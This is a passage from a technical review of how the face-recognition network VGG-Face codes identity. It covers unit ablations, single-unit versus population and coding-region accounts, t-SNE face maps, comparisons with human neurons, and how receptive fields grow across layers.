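Neither shuffle shows that identity-selective units are important, because both disrupt selective and non-selective units alike. Shuffling does not change which pixels can reach a unit, so every unit keeps a receptive field of the same size in the same place. Recognition still collapses, so receptive fields cannot be sufficient for it. This supports what Wang and colleagues concluded about receptive fields, but only weakly, because scrambled weights would stop the network working on almost any account of it, including one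 in which units add up face parts without integrating them holistically.

### Selective units in other image networks

Researchers have argued for years about whether selective units matter to image networks. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image, such as a kind of object, poorly predicted how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, because removing a selective unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while hardly changing the average. Selectivity predicted these class-specific losses reasonably well.

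*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also points out that removing a unit can impair recognition of a class other than the one it prefers, and that removing units one at a time can make them all look unimportant, because other units may do the same job. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), removing class-selective neurons did more damage early in training than later.

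The equivalent test for faces would be to remove the units that encode one celebrity and see whether the network's accuracy falls more for that celebrity than for the others. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because they removed the single-identity units for all 50 people at once.

Prince and colleagues ran such a test on categories. They switched off the units selective for faces, scenes, bodies or words throughout a network, one group at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell for each of 1,000 kinds of object after each lesion. The losses from different lesions were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. If only the size of a lesion mattered, the same categories should lose the most accuracy each time. This is good evidence that the groups of units have different functions.

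Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, studied a VGG-16 trained on both faces and objects. Switching off the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for faces reduced its accuracy at recognising people from 92.54% to 30.45%. A large fall was to be expected, because they had chosen the filters by how much damage their removal caused. However, the network recovered fully after retraining with those filters permanently off. A trained network can therefore depend heavily on certain units even though other units could learn the same function.

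Units can affect a model's perception even if their preferences are weak. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, arranged a model's units on a sheet so that neighbours respond similarly, and found a cluster that prefers faces. Its d′ for faces was only 0.36, below the 0.65 that Lado and Dobs required, although the two studies may not have calculated d′ the same way. In general, suppressing one of the model's clusters selectively impaired the model's perception, and stimulating one biased it.

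Other recent work has found selective units that contribute little. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) finds that the most active features in the late layers of a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, do not drive the classification and can even work against it.

The clearest example that a unit's selectivity doesn't establish its importance comes from radar images, not faces. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a network that fills in missing parts of radar images affected by a grainy noise called speckle. They found 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle and reset them to the values they would have had without it. This made the reconstructions slightly worse. Resetting 64 other neurons, chosen by their estimated effect on the result, recovered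 44.1% of the lost quality on new scenes, while random sets of 64 recovered at most 5.1% in a similar test. When they reset the 64 neurons but kept the speckle-selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

The activations of identity-selective units could reflect who is in the picture but have little effect on the network's answer. Holding these units at their average activation, instead of setting them to zero, would test this by removing their information about identity without also weakening the input to the next layer.

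## Is a person coded by one unit or by many together?

Many units in VGG-Face respond unusually strongly to one person or to a few. But a unit that responds most strongly to one actress may be just one of thousands that help distinguish her from other people, so its selectivity doesn't show whether the network represents her with one unit or many.

There are three main accounts of how a network or a brain could represent people. On the one-unit account, each person has a unit that responds to any picture of them and to nobody else. On the region account, a unit responds to everyone whose face falls within one area of a feature space, called its coding region, so the people it responds to look alike. On the population account, a pattern of activations across many units represents each person, and each unit contributes to the patterns of many people.

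Simple formulas make the difference clearer. Suppose x is a list of numbers that describe a face. A dedicated unit gives 1 if the face belongs to its person and 0 otherwise. A region unit might give

exp(−‖x − c‖² / 2s²)

which is highest for a face at the centre of the region, c, and falls towards zero in every direction, at a rate that depends on s. In a population code, a unit often gives a weighted sum, w · x, which rises steadily in one direction across the space. Researchers call this axis coding. The same response from one such unit fits a great many faces, so it takes several units with different weights to pin down a single face.

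VGG-Face's builders assigned one person to each unit in its output layer, FC8, so that layer codes each person with a single unit. This kind of code needs a new unit for every new person, whereas a code that uses patterns across units can reuse the same ones. Even 20 units that can only be on or off have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns. Wang and colleagues think the network uses several kinds of code. They propose that its units compute weighted sums of the previous layer's features, that some units in FC6 and FC7 have coding regions that convert features into identities, and that the output layer identifies the person.

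### One person out of 50

Whether a unit counts as single-identity depends on who else is in the photographs, so finding such units doesn't by itself show that one unit codes a person. If a unit responds to only one of 50 randomly chosen people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all people it responds to is about 0.05% to 11%, which means that among 1,000 other people it might respond to none or to about a hundred.

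Some neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus respond to many different pictures of one person, and neuroscientists often call them concept cells. But a patient can view only a limited number of faces in a session, so nobody can show that such a neuron responds to that person alone.

### Mapping responses onto a face space

To test the region account, one needs a space in which similar faces lie close together. Each photograph produces 4,096 activations in FC6, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Wang and colleagues reduced this to a flat map with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), an algorithm for visualising complicated data. For each pair of photographs i and j, t-SNE turns their distance in the full space into a probability p_ij that they are neighbours. It does the same with their distance on the map to get q_ij, and then moves the points around to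 make this sum as small as possible:

Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The sum grows much more if the map separates two photographs that were close neighbours than if it puts two unrelated photographs side by side.

Photographs of the same person cluster together on the resulting map. One dimension roughly separates men from women, and darker-skinned faces are concentrated in one corner, although the algorithm had no labels for gender or skin colour.

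Wang and colleagues then looked for each unit's coding region in three steps:

1. They weighted each photograph's point by the unit's activation and blurred the result, which gave a smooth map of where the unit responds.
2. They shuffled the face labels 1,000 times and made a new map each time, to see what would happen if the unit's activation had nothing to do with position.
3. They marked the places where the real map was higher than chance would allow (P < 0.01), leaving out small patches and edges with no faces.

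Wang and colleagues give the minimum size of a region as 0.23 of the whole space. This must be a misprint, because their regions typically cover only 5% to 6% of it.

This method produced the shares given earlier for multiple-identity units that encode neighbours, 24.9% in FC6 and 36.5% in FC7. Single-identity units had smaller regions, as expected, because one person's photographs take up less of the map than several people's. Together, the regions of all the units covered about 55% to 60% of the map.

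The shuffling alone doesn't show that a unit responds to people who look alike. Ten photographs of one person already lie close together, so a unit that strongly prefers that person will produce a dense patch, and shuffling single photographs will break it up. The better evidence is that several of a unit's encoded people share a region. If a region covers 5% to 6% of the map and already contains one of the unit's encoded people, a second person picked at random would fall in it about one time in 18. The observed shares are much higher, but the comparison is rough because the method draws each region around the unit's own responses, and the region can stretch to include a second person nearby. Shuffling whole people, with their ten photographs kept together, would give a proper estimate of chance.

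A coding region also doesn't rule out axis coding. If a unit's response rises steadily across the map, the people who evoke responses more than two standard deviations above the mean will tend to lie near one edge, and the method could mark that edge as a region. Testing faces further out in the same direction would distinguish the two, because an axis unit would respond to them even more strongly and a region unit would respond less.

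### What the flat map distorts

A flat map cannot preserve all the distances in a space of 4,096 dimensions. For example, 50 people could all be equally far from one another in the full space, but at most three could be on a flat map. The algorithm therefore has to misplace some people, so two who are close together on the map may be far apart in the full space.

Areas on the map are unreliable too. The perplexity setting controls how much t-SNE favours local neighbourhoods over the overall layout, and changing it can spread out a dense group of faces or pack it together. The layout also depends on which photographs are included, and adding photographs of new people can move the others. It is therefore safer to read "5% to 6% of the space" as describing these photographs. If they were spread evenly, a region of that size would contain about 28 of the 500 photographs, or about as many as there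 are of three people.

Wang and colleagues got similar results with other perplexities and with a three-dimensional map. They also made maps with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) and principal component analysis (PCA). Agreement with PCA is more reassuring than agreement with UMAP, because UMAP, like t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbours together and so may produce similar errors. PCA keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most, so its errors are different: it can place very different faces on top of each other, but it never pulls neighbours apart.

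The last check used the full feature space instead of a map. The people a unit encoded were significantly closer together in that space than people it did not encode, so their resemblance isn't an artefact of flattening the space. But this result is an average, so it doesn't confirm that a quarter or a third of the units have a single compact region, or that the regions are the size they appear to be on the map.

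None of these checks addresses the problem that the distances are computed from the same units being tested. One unit among 4,096 has little effect on the distances. But if a few hundred units respond strongly to the same two people, they bring those people closer in the space, and each of the units then appears to prefer neighbours. A map made from a different network, or from people's judgements of similarity, would avoid this.

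### Neurons that respond to people who look alike

Human neurons allow a cleaner test because the map can come from VGG-Face and the responses from a brain. Cao, Wang and colleagues ran this test in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (2025), showing the same 500 celebrity photographs to 12 epilepsy patients and analysing 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus.

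They found 155 identity neurons, of which 53 responded to one person and 102 to several. They applied the rules used for VGG-Face, but with an ANOVA threshold of 5% instead of 1%. About 79 of the 1,577 neurons would pass that ANOVA by chance, and perhaps two-thirds of those would also pass the second rule. The total is well above chance, but between a third and a half of the 155 may not be identity neurons.

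Of the 102 neurons that responded to several people, 42 (41%) responded to people who lay in the same region of the map for at least one of four late layers. On the FC6 map alone, 27 neurons (26%) did so, and on the FC7 map alone, 30 (29%) did. These shares are close to the 24.9% and 36.5% for the units of VGG-Face, even though the maps were made without data from the neurons.

The neurons might instead respond to people whom the patient associates with each other, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton. Five of the patients rated how alike each pair of celebrities looked and how closely they associated the two. The ratings were correlated (r = 0.40), so visual similarity and association are hard to separate completely. Of the 62 neurons that Cao and colleagues tested in these patients, 16 had responses that followed visual similarity only, six association only, 21 both, and 19 neither.

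Experiments with unfamiliar faces make association less likely as a full explanation. Cao and colleagues showed patients 144 photographs of strangers and placed them on a shared map with the celebrities. For 26 neurons, some strangers fell inside the region marked out by the celebrity photographs, and these neurons responded more to those strangers than to the ones outside it. The regions therefore predicted responses to new faces, but the effect was small (d = 0.18). Cao and colleagues also found 61 neurons with coding regions for computer-generated faces, which the patients could have known almost nothing about.

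The timing fits the idea that coding regions are an intermediate stage between features and people. Neurons that responded to people who look alike began to distinguish faces after about 264 milliseconds, compared with 387 for neurons that followed association and 438 for those that responded to one person. This order doesn't show that the earlier neurons provide input to the later ones.

Cao and colleagues also tested for axis coding and found that it explained the responses of only a small, non-significant share of these neurons. Axis coding is well established in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, an earlier stage of visual processing. The region account therefore has better support in the human amygdala and hippocampus than in VGG-Face, where neither the map nor the test rules out axis coding.

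### A network in which every unit separates people

The best support for the population account comes from studies of a different network, which has 101 layers and was trained to recognize faces on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, as did Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*. Once the output units are removed, the network's top layer has 512 units, whose activations serve as the description of a face.

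Parde and colleagues ran an ANOVA on each of the 512 units, using 22,248 images of 3,531 people. Every unit's responses differed significantly between people, even after correcting for the number of tests. With so many images, identity can have a significant effect while explaining only about 1.5% of a unit's variance, so the size of the effect is more informative. Identity explained 69.1% of the variance on average and at least 65.7% in every unit.

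These figures need the same correction for chance as those for VGG-Face. With only about six images per person, a unit that ignored identity would score 3,530/22,247, or 16%. The correction gives

1 − (1 − 0.691) × 22,247 / 18,717 ≈ 0.63

where 18,717 is the number of images minus the number of people. So identity really accounts for about 63% of the variance in a typical unit. For comparison, a VGG-Face unit needs a corrected figure of only about 5% to count as identity-selective.

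Parde and colleagues then asked how many units are enough to recognise a face. Using only a random set of units each time, they measured how similar the activations were within each of almost 31 million pairs of images. They summarised the results as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that two images of the same person produce more similar activations than two images of different people, and is 0.5 for guessing.

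| Number of units | AUC |
|---|---|
| 512 | About 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

The choice of units made little difference. The units were also nearly uncorrelated, so each seems to provide different information about identity. This explains why a few units can identify people well and why the network can lose many without much harm.

With an AUC of 0.95, sixteen units are enough to judge fairly well whether two photographs show the same person, but not to pick one person out of thousands. Suppose a gallery has one photograph of the right person and one of each of 3,000 others. On average, about 5% of the others, or 150 people, would look more similar to a new photograph of the right person than that person's own gallery photograph does.

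### Meaning in directions

The same units also contain information about gender and the angle of the head, but much less than they contain about identity. On average, gender accounted for 0.45% of a unit's variance and head angle for 0.2%. But using all 512 units together, Parde and colleagues could classify gender correctly 91.1% of the time and estimate head angle to within about seven degrees.

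A group of units can reveal something that no single unit does. For example, let g be a number that depends on gender and v one that depends on viewpoint, and suppose unit A's activation is g + v and unit B's is g − v. Neither activation alone gives the gender, because different combinations of gender and viewpoint can produce the same value. But A + B = 2g, which depends only on gender, and A − B = 2v, which depends only on viewpoint. The sum and the difference each correspond to a direction in the space of activations. Each unit also corresponds to a direction, but in this example that direction mixes gender and viewpoint.

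Parde and colleagues found something similar in the real network. They used PCA to find the main directions in which the 512 activations vary, ranked by how much variance each explains. Identity depended mostly on the first 150 or so, gender on those from about 150 to 200, and viewpoint on the rest. Every unit was about as closely aligned with the gender and viewpoint directions as with the identity ones. They conclude that meaning lies in directions across the whole layer and can't be read off a single unit.

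This is to be expected from the way Parde and colleagues compared faces, which was by the angle between their lists of unit activations. Rotating the whole activation space changes every unit's activations but leaves the angles, and therefore the matches, the same. The comparison therefore gives no special role to the directions that correspond to single units.

This argument applies less well to FC6 and FC7 in VGG-Face, where a ReLU sets each unit's negative values to zero. Rotating the space before that step would change which values become zero, and so change what the next layer receives. The ReLU therefore distinguishes these units from random directions, although this doesn't guarantee that the units correspond to anything a person would recognise.

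It is also unclear how far the conclusion extends to brains, as Parde and colleagues suggest it may. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021) reports that single neurons in macaques closely match single factors such as age or gender, and that new faces could be reconstructed from the signals of a handful of cells. If that is right, neurons may represent meaningful directions, at least in part of the monkey brain.

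Populations of network units and neurons can also resemble each other without any unit matching any neuron. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of people in each layer of VGG-Face and in recorded neurons. They defined distance as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the activation patterns the two people produced. Distances in monkey inferotemporal cortex matched those in the middle and later layers, and distances in the human amygdala and hippocampus matched those in the top layers. These matches do not require individual units to have a preferred person.

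### How far the findings conflict

Wang and colleagues cite the 2020 preprint as consistent with their lesion results, and much of the two studies' evidence is compatible. Both teams found that many units help distinguish people. They disagree more about whether all units do and what it means for a unit to prefer someone.

Wang and colleagues found many non-selective units, whereas Parde and colleagues found none. The design of the networks is a more likely explanation than the difference in tests. The 101-layer network learned to distinguish 58,020 people with 512 top-layer units, or about 113 people per unit. VGG-Face has 4,096 units in FC7 for 2,622 people, so it has room for units that contribute little. The tests probably aren't the reason, because with ten photographs each of 50 people, a typical unit from the 101-layer network would have an F of about 18, far above the threshold of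 1.58 for VGG-Face.

The disagreement over preferences is harder to resolve. Parde and colleagues call their units "identity-separator units" because low and intermediate activations, not only high ones, help to separate people. DeepID2+ also had units whose low activation could identify a person. On this view, describing a unit by the people who activate it most is misleading.

A unit whose average activations follow a normal distribution, with no person standing out at the top, would still encode about one of 50 people. Among 3,531 people, it would encode about 80. Depending on which 50 people are in the photographs, the unit could encode nobody, one person or several, each with a probability of roughly one in three. The same unit could therefore count as single-identity with one set of celebrities and as multiple-identity with another.

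This would also explain why most multiple-identity units in VGG-Face encode people who do not look alike. Two people can both be at the high end of one direction and differ in almost every other. The region account fits only the minority of units whose people are neighbours, and Wang and colleagues offer no comparable explanation for the others.

Recent work on language models gives more weight to single units. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that roughly 90% of neurons in one such model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires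 changing many neurons. Even if single units are easy to interpret, the coding of a fact or a person may still depend on many of them.

One could test whether single units in VGG-Face encode people more often than random directions do. This would mean taking 4,096 random weighted sums of the FC7 activations, treating each as a unit, and counting how many encode one person, several people or several people who look alike. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used random directions as a baseline for neurons in language models. If random directions in VGG-Face produced the same counts as its real units, the selectivity of single units would reveal little beyond how the whole layer arranges faces. If the real units encoded single people or groups of similar people much more often, there would be good reason to study them one at a time.

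## How does the region of the image that feeds a unit grow from layer to layer?

Regardless of how VGG-Face codes a person, each unit can respond only to the part of the photograph that feeds into it, called its receptive field. Receptive fields grow from 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer to 196 × 196 in the last convolutional layer. These sizes depend only on the network's layout, so one can calculate them without training or running it.

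### Adding up the pixels

Height and width work the same way, so one row of pixels is enough to show the calculation. A unit in Conv1_1 gets input from three neighbouring pixels. A unit in Conv1_2 gets input from three neighbouring Conv1_1 units, whose fields start one pixel apart, so it covers 3 + 2 = 5 pixels. Pool1 then keeps one value out of every two, which leaves its units two pixels apart. The next filter is still three units wide, but it now adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels. In general,

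new size = old size + (k − 1) × (product of earlier strides)

where k is the width of the layer's kernel. A layer's stride is the step between its neighbouring positions, which is 1 for a convolutional layer in VGG-Face and 2 for a pooling step. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solved this recursion to get the size in one step:

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) × Π_{i<l} s_i

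| Layer | Kernel width | Product of earlier strides | Receptive field (pixels across) | Share of the image, central unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1_1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.02% |
| Pool1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.07% |
| Conv2_2 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 0.4% |
| Pool2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 0.5% |
| Conv3_3 | 3 | 4 | 40 | 3% |
| Pool3 | 2 | 4 | 44 | 4% |
| Conv4_3 | 3 | 8 | 92 | 17% |
| Pool4 | 2 | 8 | 100 | 20% |
| Conv5_3 | 3 | 16 | 196 | 77% |
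| Pool5 | 2 | 16 | 212 | 90% |
| FC6 | 7 | 32 | 404 | 100% |

In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) list the same sizes up to Pool5 for the object version of the network. They also point out that a fully connected layer is equivalent to a convolutional layer whose filter is as large as its input map. FC6 therefore has a 7 × 7 kernel, and its field is 212 + 6 × 32 = 404 pixels across. In *Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs*, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2014) give the same figure for VGG-16 run on larger pictures. In a 224-pixel photograph the field extends 90 pixels past every edge, so each FC6 unit gets input from the whole picture.

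Depth and pooling enlarge the receptive field in the network Wang and colleagues studied, while the kernels stay at 3 × 3 throughout. Each convolution adds 2 pixels to the field's width in the first block and 32 in the fifth, where four pooling steps have spaced its inputs 16 pixels apart. Without any pooling, the 13 convolutional layers would reach only 27 pixels. Wang and colleagues write that later units encode more holistic information "with the increase of kernel size in later layers", which contradicts the fixed kernel size in their methods section. They may have meant the size of the receptive field.

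### Centre and corner

The table gives the full size of each field, but many units receive less than that from the photograph because their fields extend past its edge. Araujo and colleagues also derived a formula for a field's position. For the unit in column u of Conv5_3, counting from zero, the field starts at pixel 16u − 90 and ends 195 pixels later. In column 6, it runs from pixel 6 to pixel 201, entirely inside the photograph. If the unit's row is also central, its field covers 196² / 224², or 77%, of the image.

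In column 0, the field runs from pixel −90 to pixel 105. The negative positions contain only the zeros that the network adds around the edges of its maps. A corner unit therefore gets input from 106 × 106 pixels, or 22% of the image. Only the four central positions in the 14 × 14 map have their whole field inside the photograph. Averaged across all positions, the field covers about 47% of the image.

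In a face network, the corners are at a further disadvantage because the face is in the middle. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) argued in *MobileFaceNets* that a corner unit in the last map carries less information about an aligned face than a central one, so a network shouldn't weight all positions equally. They replaced the averaging step in an existing network with one that learns a separate weight for each position in each channel. Accuracy rose from 98.58% to 98.88% on Labelled Faces in the Wild, and from 88.81% to 90.67% on AgeDB-30, a harder test with people photographed at different ages. These gains support the argument that positions differ in value, but the comparison doesn't measure any unit's receptive field.

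### The part of the field that matters

Even inside the photograph, some pixels in a unit's receptive field affect it much more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence as ∂y/∂x, the rate at which the unit's activation y changes with the pixel's value x. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is more than negligible.

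Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths lead from them to the unit. Take two layers of filters that are three wide, with every weight equal to one. The unit covers five pixels, and the numbers of paths from them are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has nine paths and each corner pixel has one. As layers are added, the counts approach a bell curve. For n layers with equal weights and no pooling, its standard deviation is

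√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

or about 0.8√n pixels for a kernel width of 3. The full field grows in proportion to n, so the effective field takes up a smaller and smaller share of it.

Pooling makes the effective field grow faster. A rough calculation for VGG-Face, which assumes equal weights and treats max-pooling as averaging, gives the effective field a standard deviation of about 13 pixels at Conv4_3 and 26 at Conv5_3. About 91% of the influence on a central Conv5_3 unit would then come from a square of 106 × 106 pixels, or 29% of the area of its full receptive field. This doubling agrees with *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026), which reports that effective fields in the object network ResNet-50 grow between stages by a factor of about 2, the stride ratio.

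Trained weights are not equal, so measurements are a better guide to the region's actual size. In *ParseNet*, Liu, Rabinovich and Berg (2015) slid a small patch of random noise across an image and recorded where it changed the activation of a unit in a version of VGG-16 adapted to label every pixel. The full field in the last layer was 404 × 404 pixels, but the region that affected the unit covered barely a quarter of the image. *FFNet* (2024) reports measurements for newer networks, based on 50 photographs and the central position of the last map. The smallest rectangle containing half of the total influence covered 7.9% of the image in ConvNeXt-B and 3.6% in Swin-B. The smallest containing 99% covered 64.6% and 41.4%, respectively. These networks were trained on objects and scenes, so the percentages may not apply to VGG-Face, but the concentration near the centre probably does.

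Training can also change the effective field, but not the full field. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained on street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels across, and the effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 afterwards.

The effective field depends on the weights and, because of the ReLUs, on the photograph, which makes it harder to separate region from combination as explanations of selectivity. If an identity-selective unit had an unusually wide effective field, that would partly reflect how the network combines its input. Only the full field is purely a matter of region. Comparing the effective fields of selective and non-selective units at the same position would still show whether the selective ones draw on more of the face.

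### Selectivity with a field of three pixels

Some units in Conv1_1, the first layer, already meet Wang and colleagues' definition of identity selectivity, although each receives input from only nine pixels. Those pixels are in the same place in every photograph. If they usually fall on a cheek, the unit's activation would vary with skin tone and lighting. The pixels of a unit a little lower might usually fall on the lips, and that unit would respond to lipstick. Such a cue could easily be enough for a unit to pass the lenient ANOVA, even if its activation carries no information about the shape of the face.

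Face selectivity has a different pattern across layers. In the untrained AlexNets that Baek and colleagues studied, face-selective units made up 0.008% of the first convolutional layer, 0.047% of the second and about 0.5% of each of the next three. The comparison with VGG-Face is loose because the networks, training and thresholds all differ. But the difference in pattern makes sense, because a patch of colour can separate two celebrities' photographs more easily than it can separate faces from objects.

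Simple cues seem to matter much less in later layers. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* compares a face network with recordings from the human brain. In the layers that matched the brain, removing the background, changing the luminance or turning the faces grey had no significant effect on the network's representations. Larger changes to a picture did alter them, even when the person stayed the same, so these layers still depended partly on the particular photograph. Repeating the grey and luminance tests on the early units of VGG-Face would show how many of them are selective because of colour or brightness.

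Receptive field growth therefore can't explain why units pass the identity test. It could still help explain why later units keep distinguishing people when the lighting or picture style changes. For example, only the early layers failed on caricatures.

### Accuracy stops rising before the field stops growing

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on whole layers and found similar accuracy in the last five (Conv5_3, Pool5, FC6, FC7 and FC8), although the share of identity-selective units varied greatly across them. They suggest that Conv5_3, which comes before the fully connected layers, may already contain enough information to identify the people. The receptive field grows from 196 pixels in Conv5_3 to 404 in FC6, but the classifier's accuracy barely improves.

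Accuracy may have levelled off because 50 people are too easy to tell apart, which left it no room to rise. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy also levelled off on harder sets of pictures, where it was lower overall. On upside-down faces, accuracy instead fell in the later layers, even though turning a photograph upside down does not change the size of any unit's receptive field.

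A bigger problem with using these results to judge receptive fields is that the classifier takes input from units at every position, so it has access to the whole photograph whichever layer it uses. The fields in Conv1_1 are tiny, but together they cover all 224 × 224 pixels. The rise in accuracy from Conv1_1 to Conv5_3 must therefore come from how the layers in between process the same pixels, not from the classifier receiving more of the picture. Larger fields may still be necessary for some of that processing.

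The classifier also does some combining of its own. Its measure of similarity, K, can be written as a product with one factor per unit:

K(x, y) = Π_i exp(−γ (x_i − y_i)²)

Suppose some units respond only to the eyes and others only to the mouth. A mismatch in the mouth units multiplies the whole similarity by a number below one, so the effect of matching eyes depends on the mouth. The classifier is then doing the integration defined earlier. It could therefore reach high accuracy at Conv5_3 even if no single unit in that layer combined eyes and mouth. Training the classifier on the 512 channels at a single position, and repeating this for each position and layer, would show what one receptive field provides.

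### Deep networks with small fields

In VGG-Face, the receptive field grows with the number of processing steps, so it is hard to tell which of them improves recognition. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*. They cut aligned 112 × 112 pixel face photographs into patches and trained a 100-layer network for each patch position, with mirror-image positions sharing a network. A network's receptive field could not extend beyond its patch, however deep the network was. The task was to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, so guessing would be right half the time.

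They then built a second kind of network, RRFNet, which processes several patches separately and averages the results into one description of the face. For comparison, they trained BagNets on faces. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, had designed these networks to classify objects from small features without using their spatial arrangement. With 33 × 33 pixel features, a BagNet's top five guesses included the right answer for 87.6% of photographs.

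| Input | Share of the picture per field | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 100% | 95.09% |
| Best single 56 × 56 patch | 25% | 94.41% |
| Best single 28 × 28 patch | 6% | 89.08% |
| Worst single 28 × 28 patch | 6% | 59.09% |
| RRFNet, five 56 × 56 patches | 25% | 95.46% to 95.69% |
| RRFNet, 33 patches of 28 × 28 | 6% | 94.99% to 95.20% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 fields | 9% | 92.75% |
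| BagNet, 17 × 17 fields | 2% | 91.06% |

On Labelled Faces in the Wild, the easiest of the seven benchmarks, a single 28 × 28 patch was enough to score 98.80%. Relative to the whole image, that patch is roughly the size of the receptive field of a Conv4_1 unit in VGG-Face, which covers 60 × 60 pixels, or 7% of the image. The two aren't directly comparable, since the faces may fill different amounts of the picture. But the input to a Conv4_1 unit passes through only eight convolutional layers, whereas each patch went through a 100-layer network. Much of the improvement with depth in VGG-Face may therefore come from more processing rather than larger receptive fields.

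Accuracy also depends on which part of the face a field covers, not just on its size. The best 28 × 28 patch, near the middle of the face, was 30 percentage points more accurate than the worst, in a lower corner. It did nearly as well as the least accurate 56 × 56 patch (90.15%), which has four times the area.

RRFNet also shows that a network can recognize faces well without integrating the whole face. It describes a face by averaging over patches. To compare two faces, Ozturk and colleagues add up the similarities between all pairs of patches, then divide by a factor that depends on the overall length of each description. Apart from this scaling, the eyes in one patch cannot change what the mouth in another contributes. A network could still integrate parts within a 56 × 56 patch, which spans half the width of the picture. VGG-Face may also use its large fields in ways that RRFNet cannot.

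Araujo and colleagues found that object networks with larger receptive fields tended to be more accurate, though the networks also differed in depth, width and other features. They conjectured that a large field is necessary for high-level recognition but "by no means" sufficient. For faces, results with small patches cast doubt on whether a large field is necessary. Wang and colleagues' claim that the receptive field is not the only source of identity selectivity is therefore well supported, but this alone doesn't show that holistic integration is the other source.

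Receptive field sizes show roughly where in the network a unit could combine the eyes with the mouth. When a face fills the photograph, a Conv3_3 unit's field is too small to include both. A central Conv5_3 unit's field includes both, but whether the unit combines them depends on its weights and those of earlier layers.

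## Why can a receptive field not explain selectivity in fully connected layers?

All 4,096 units in FC6 get input from the whole photograph, so their receptive fields are identical. Yet they respond to different people, so receptive fields alone can't explain their identity selectivity. This doesn't show, however, that the units integrate faces holistically.

### One field, thousands of preferences

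Wang and colleagues argue briefly in their discussion that receptive fields can't be the only source of selectivity. They write that identity-selective units in early layers mostly correspond to pixels with information about the face, whereas the fully connected layers use information from every unit in the layer before. The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the argument as stated, since FC6 units might be selective precisely because their receptive fields are so large.

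The argument is stronger if it compares units within one layer. For a given photograph, let x_1 to x_25088 be the outputs of Pool5, the last pooling step. Unit j in FC6 computes

a_j = ReLU(Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j)

where w_ji is its weight for output i and b_j is a constant. Every FC6 unit receives the same x_i, so two units can respond differently only if their weights or constants differ. Suppose one unit prefers a certain actress and another prefers a certain singer. Anyone who knew only the units' receptive fields would have to predict the same preference for both, and for the other 4,094 units too. Receptive fields therefore explain none of the variation in preferences within FC6. The same goes for FC7 and FC8.

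Units with the same input can differ greatly. In the 101-layer network that Parde and colleagues studied, all 512 top-layer units receive input from the whole image, but 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in absolute value.

The argument also applies to convolutional layers, where the units at one position (one per channel) share a receptive field. The course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* call such a group a depth column. In AlexNet's first layer, for example, the 96 units of a depth column all get input from the same 11 × 11 pixels, each with its own weights. In the first layer of VGG-Face, 64 units share each 3 × 3 window, and one might respond to a vertical edge while another responds to a reddish colour. A receptive field is the region a unit's input comes from, and many different patterns can occur there.

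Convolutional layers also allow a test that fully connected layers do not. Units in the same channel have the same weights but different receptive fields, and units at the same position have the same field but different weights. In Conv5_3, which has 512 channels at 196 positions, one could measure how strongly each unit responds to each person, then calculate how much of the variation depends on the channel, the position and the combination of the two. If position accounted for most of it, the region of the face in a unit's field would be a good explanation of selectivity in that layer.

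Units might still need large receptive fields to become strongly selective, even if the weights determine which identities they select. Comparing units within FC6 can't rule this out, because their fields are all the same size. Comparing FC6 with FC7 is slightly more informative. Fields are no larger in FC7, but a larger share of its multiple-identity units are selective for people who look alike, so something other than field growth must account for the increase.

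The argument applies equally to an untrained network, since FC6 units with random weights would still respond differently to the same photograph. The fact that the weights differ therefore only partly explains selectivity, and a full explanation also depends on what the trained weights compute.

### The same field with different processing

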